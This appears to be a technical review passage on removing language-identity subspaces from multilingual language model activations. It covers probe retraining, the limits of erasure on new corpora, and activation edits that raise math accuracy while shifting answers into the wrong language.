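| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 |

Retrained probes scored above 99.7% at every layer, strength and number of directions tested, including when 100 directions were removed. Those 100 were chosen for how much translations of the same problem differ along them. With shuffled labels, a probe scored about 9%.

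On Qwen3, the frozen probe's result alone would give the false impression that the projection had removed most of the language information. To see why, suppose the first coordinate is 11 for Swahili and 9 for English, and the second is 0.1 for Swahili and −0.1 for English. A probe that relies mostly on the first coordinate puts its threshold near 10. If the projection sets that coordinate to zero, the frozen probe labels everything English and scores 50%, while a probe retrained after the projection uses the second coordinate and scores 100%.

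The example also suggests that part of the frozen probe's drop may be unrelated to language. The projection deletes the 10 that both languages share, which moves every text to one side of the threshold. If the projection restored the shared 10, as in the safer formula given earlier, the second coordinate would determine the prediction and even the frozen probe could be right every time. *Beyond Accuracy* doesn't restore the mean or test how much this matters, but removing the mean would help to explain why high-variance directions found without labels hurt the frozen probe as much as the language directions did.

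Those high-variance directions are a more demanding control than random ones. Ten random directions in Qwen2.5's 3,584 dimensions contain about 0.3% of the variance on average, so removing them will hardly affect a probe. Comparing only with random directions would have made the frozen probe's drop look specific to language.

### Why these results don't contradict the erasure theorem

The theorem requires all languages to have the same mean. LEACE and the mean-based projection in *Beyond Accuracy* guarantee this only on the texts used to fit them, and both that study and the one by Yamamoto and colleagues ran their probes on other texts.

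If a language's offset in the new texts is λ′, its mean after erasure lies at Pλ′ relative to the overall mean of those texts. The matrix P sends the offsets from the fitted texts, and any linear combination of them, to zero. If changing the corpus moves every language by the same vector, the offsets stay the same and the means remain equal. A change of domain can therefore separate the means only if it changes the differences between languages, for example because one language's translations are more literal in one corpus than in the other.

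A new language has its own offset, which doesn't have to lie in the span of the other twelve. If 95% of the squared length of Swahili's offset lies in that span, erasing the span from an offset of length 3 (a constructed figure) still leaves a difference of length 0.67. This is enough for near-perfect classification if activations vary little in that direction.

Even in new texts from the same source, a classifier could still detect some language identity, because each language's estimated mean is slightly wrong. The error is tiny in any one direction, but a classifier can combine thousands of directions. For activations with d entries and n sentences per language, an ideal linear classifier could separate two languages by at most about √(2d/n) standard deviations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so 2,560 sentences per language give a gap of up to 1.8 standard deviations, enough to tell two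 languages apart about 81% of the time. A real classifier has to learn from limited data and choose among many languages, so sampling error probably explains only part of the 50–80%.

It explains even less of the result in *Beyond Accuracy*. With 3,584 entries and 7,500 problems per language, the same formula gives at most 69% accuracy for two languages, but the probes were over 99.7% accurate with eleven. Either the language offsets differ between MATH and MGSM, or the simpler MGSM problems have such similar activations that even a small leftover offset separates the languages. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. Fitting the subspace on half of MATH and probing the other half would help distinguish them, and *Beyond Accuracy* already splits MATH this way to measure how much of the difference between translations the subspace captures.

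Han and colleagues also fitted LEACE on one corpus and tested it on another, and their language classifier scored near chance. This may be a counterexample, but their paper gives two accounts of how they trained the classifier. The main text describes training it on COCO captions and testing it on XM3600 captions, but a footnote says they refitted it on XM3600. A classifier trained on the erased COCO captions would have no language signal to learn, so it would fail on XM3600 even if language were easy to detect there. If they did refit it on XM3600, the erasure carried over unusually well.

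### Better answers in the wrong language

The remaining test concerns what a model writes after an edit. *When Less Language Is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes weakening the language subspace in the middle layers, where it might interfere with reasoning, and strengthening it near the output, where the model needs it to write in the right language. *Beyond Accuracy* tests 37 versions of this idea on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the subspace, the number of directions, the type of edit and its strength. Each version changes the prompt's activations, and the model then answers MGSM problems in eleven languages.

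| Edit | Correct answer | Requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the usual dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, usual dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with ten directions has the highest accuracy of the 37 versions tested, but almost a fifth of its answers aren't in the requested language. If only correct answers in the right language count, it scores 8.8 points lower than the unedited model. The edit with a single direction scores 1.6 points higher than the unedited model, a difference of about 44 of the 2,750 answers. Only three of the 37 versions beat the unedited model on this joint measure. The study chose the best version and scored it on the same problems, so the 1.6-point gain still needs to be confirmed on new problems.

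The limit on answer length may explain some of the extra correct answers. The model could write only 512 tokens, and without any edit, 79% of its Telugu answers and 37% of its Bengali answers reached that limit. In a set of questions that Yamamoto and colleagues timed on Llama, the average was 601 tokens in Telugu and 83 in English. An edit that makes the model answer a Telugu problem in English gives it room to finish, which could raise accuracy without improving its reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* flags versions that change how often answers reach the limit, but doesn't correct for this effect.

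Changing only the prompt had a similar effect. When the worked examples and answer cue were in English and the problem stayed in its own language, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 65 points. Explicitly asking GLM-Z1 for the original language restored most of that language's use. But the joint score was then slightly higher than with an ordinary prompt in one run (72.5% against 70.4%) and slightly lower in the other (72.0% against 73.8%).

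Language switching does not appear to explain the gains that Zhao and colleagues claimed. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, they reported accuracy gains of 0.9 to 2.4 points in the same four models, while the share of answers in the right language stayed the same or rose. Their released code chooses a separate strength for each language, using a score that rewards both accuracy and answering in the right language, whereas *Beyond Accuracy* applies one fixed schedule to all languages. If Zhao and colleagues chose the strengths on the same problems they reported results for, their gains would be somewhat inflated.

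Yamamoto and colleagues reran the method on their three models and four question-answering benchmarks, choosing the strengths on separate development questions. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve cases. The share of answers in the right language never fell by more than 0.9 points, so weakening the language subspace doesn't have to make a model switch languages. But on GMMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell in all three models, most in Llama, where it went from 48.4% to 43.7%.

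Most of these edits only weaken the language component, usually by 30% in the middle layers. Anyone who knew the subspace could reverse this exactly, so the activation still contains the language information. But the model's later layers were trained with that component at its original strength.

### Concept loss, incomplete erasure or an irrelevant signal

The evidence is clearest for incomplete erasure. After erasure, a retrained probe could still identify the six new languages in the study by Yamamoto and colleagues and all eleven in *Beyond Accuracy*. If a researcher fits a language subspace on news in 12 languages and applies it to Swahili reviews, she should expect much of the Swahili offset to remain. She needs to fit the subspace on reviews that include Swahili, then train a new probe on held-out reviews.

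A study can show that the language signal didn't matter only if the erasure succeeded and the result didn't change. Han and colleagues come closest to meeting both conditions. Their retrieval scores barely moved, but whether the erasure succeeded depends on how they trained the classifier. Their finding applies to choosing among captions in one language. The signal can matter a great deal in pools that mix languages, as the results with court summaries and Chinese queries show.

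None of the four studies clearly demonstrates concept loss. The fall from 62.62% to 53.82% doesn't show it, because the choice of language got worse while more of the answers were correct than before. Llama's fall on GMMLU is a better candidate, since the share of answers in the right language stayed at about 94%. But that edit also strengthens the language component in the upper layers, which alone could disrupt the model. Researchers would need to apply the same schedule to random and high-variance directions and find a smaller drop before attributing the fall to lost content.
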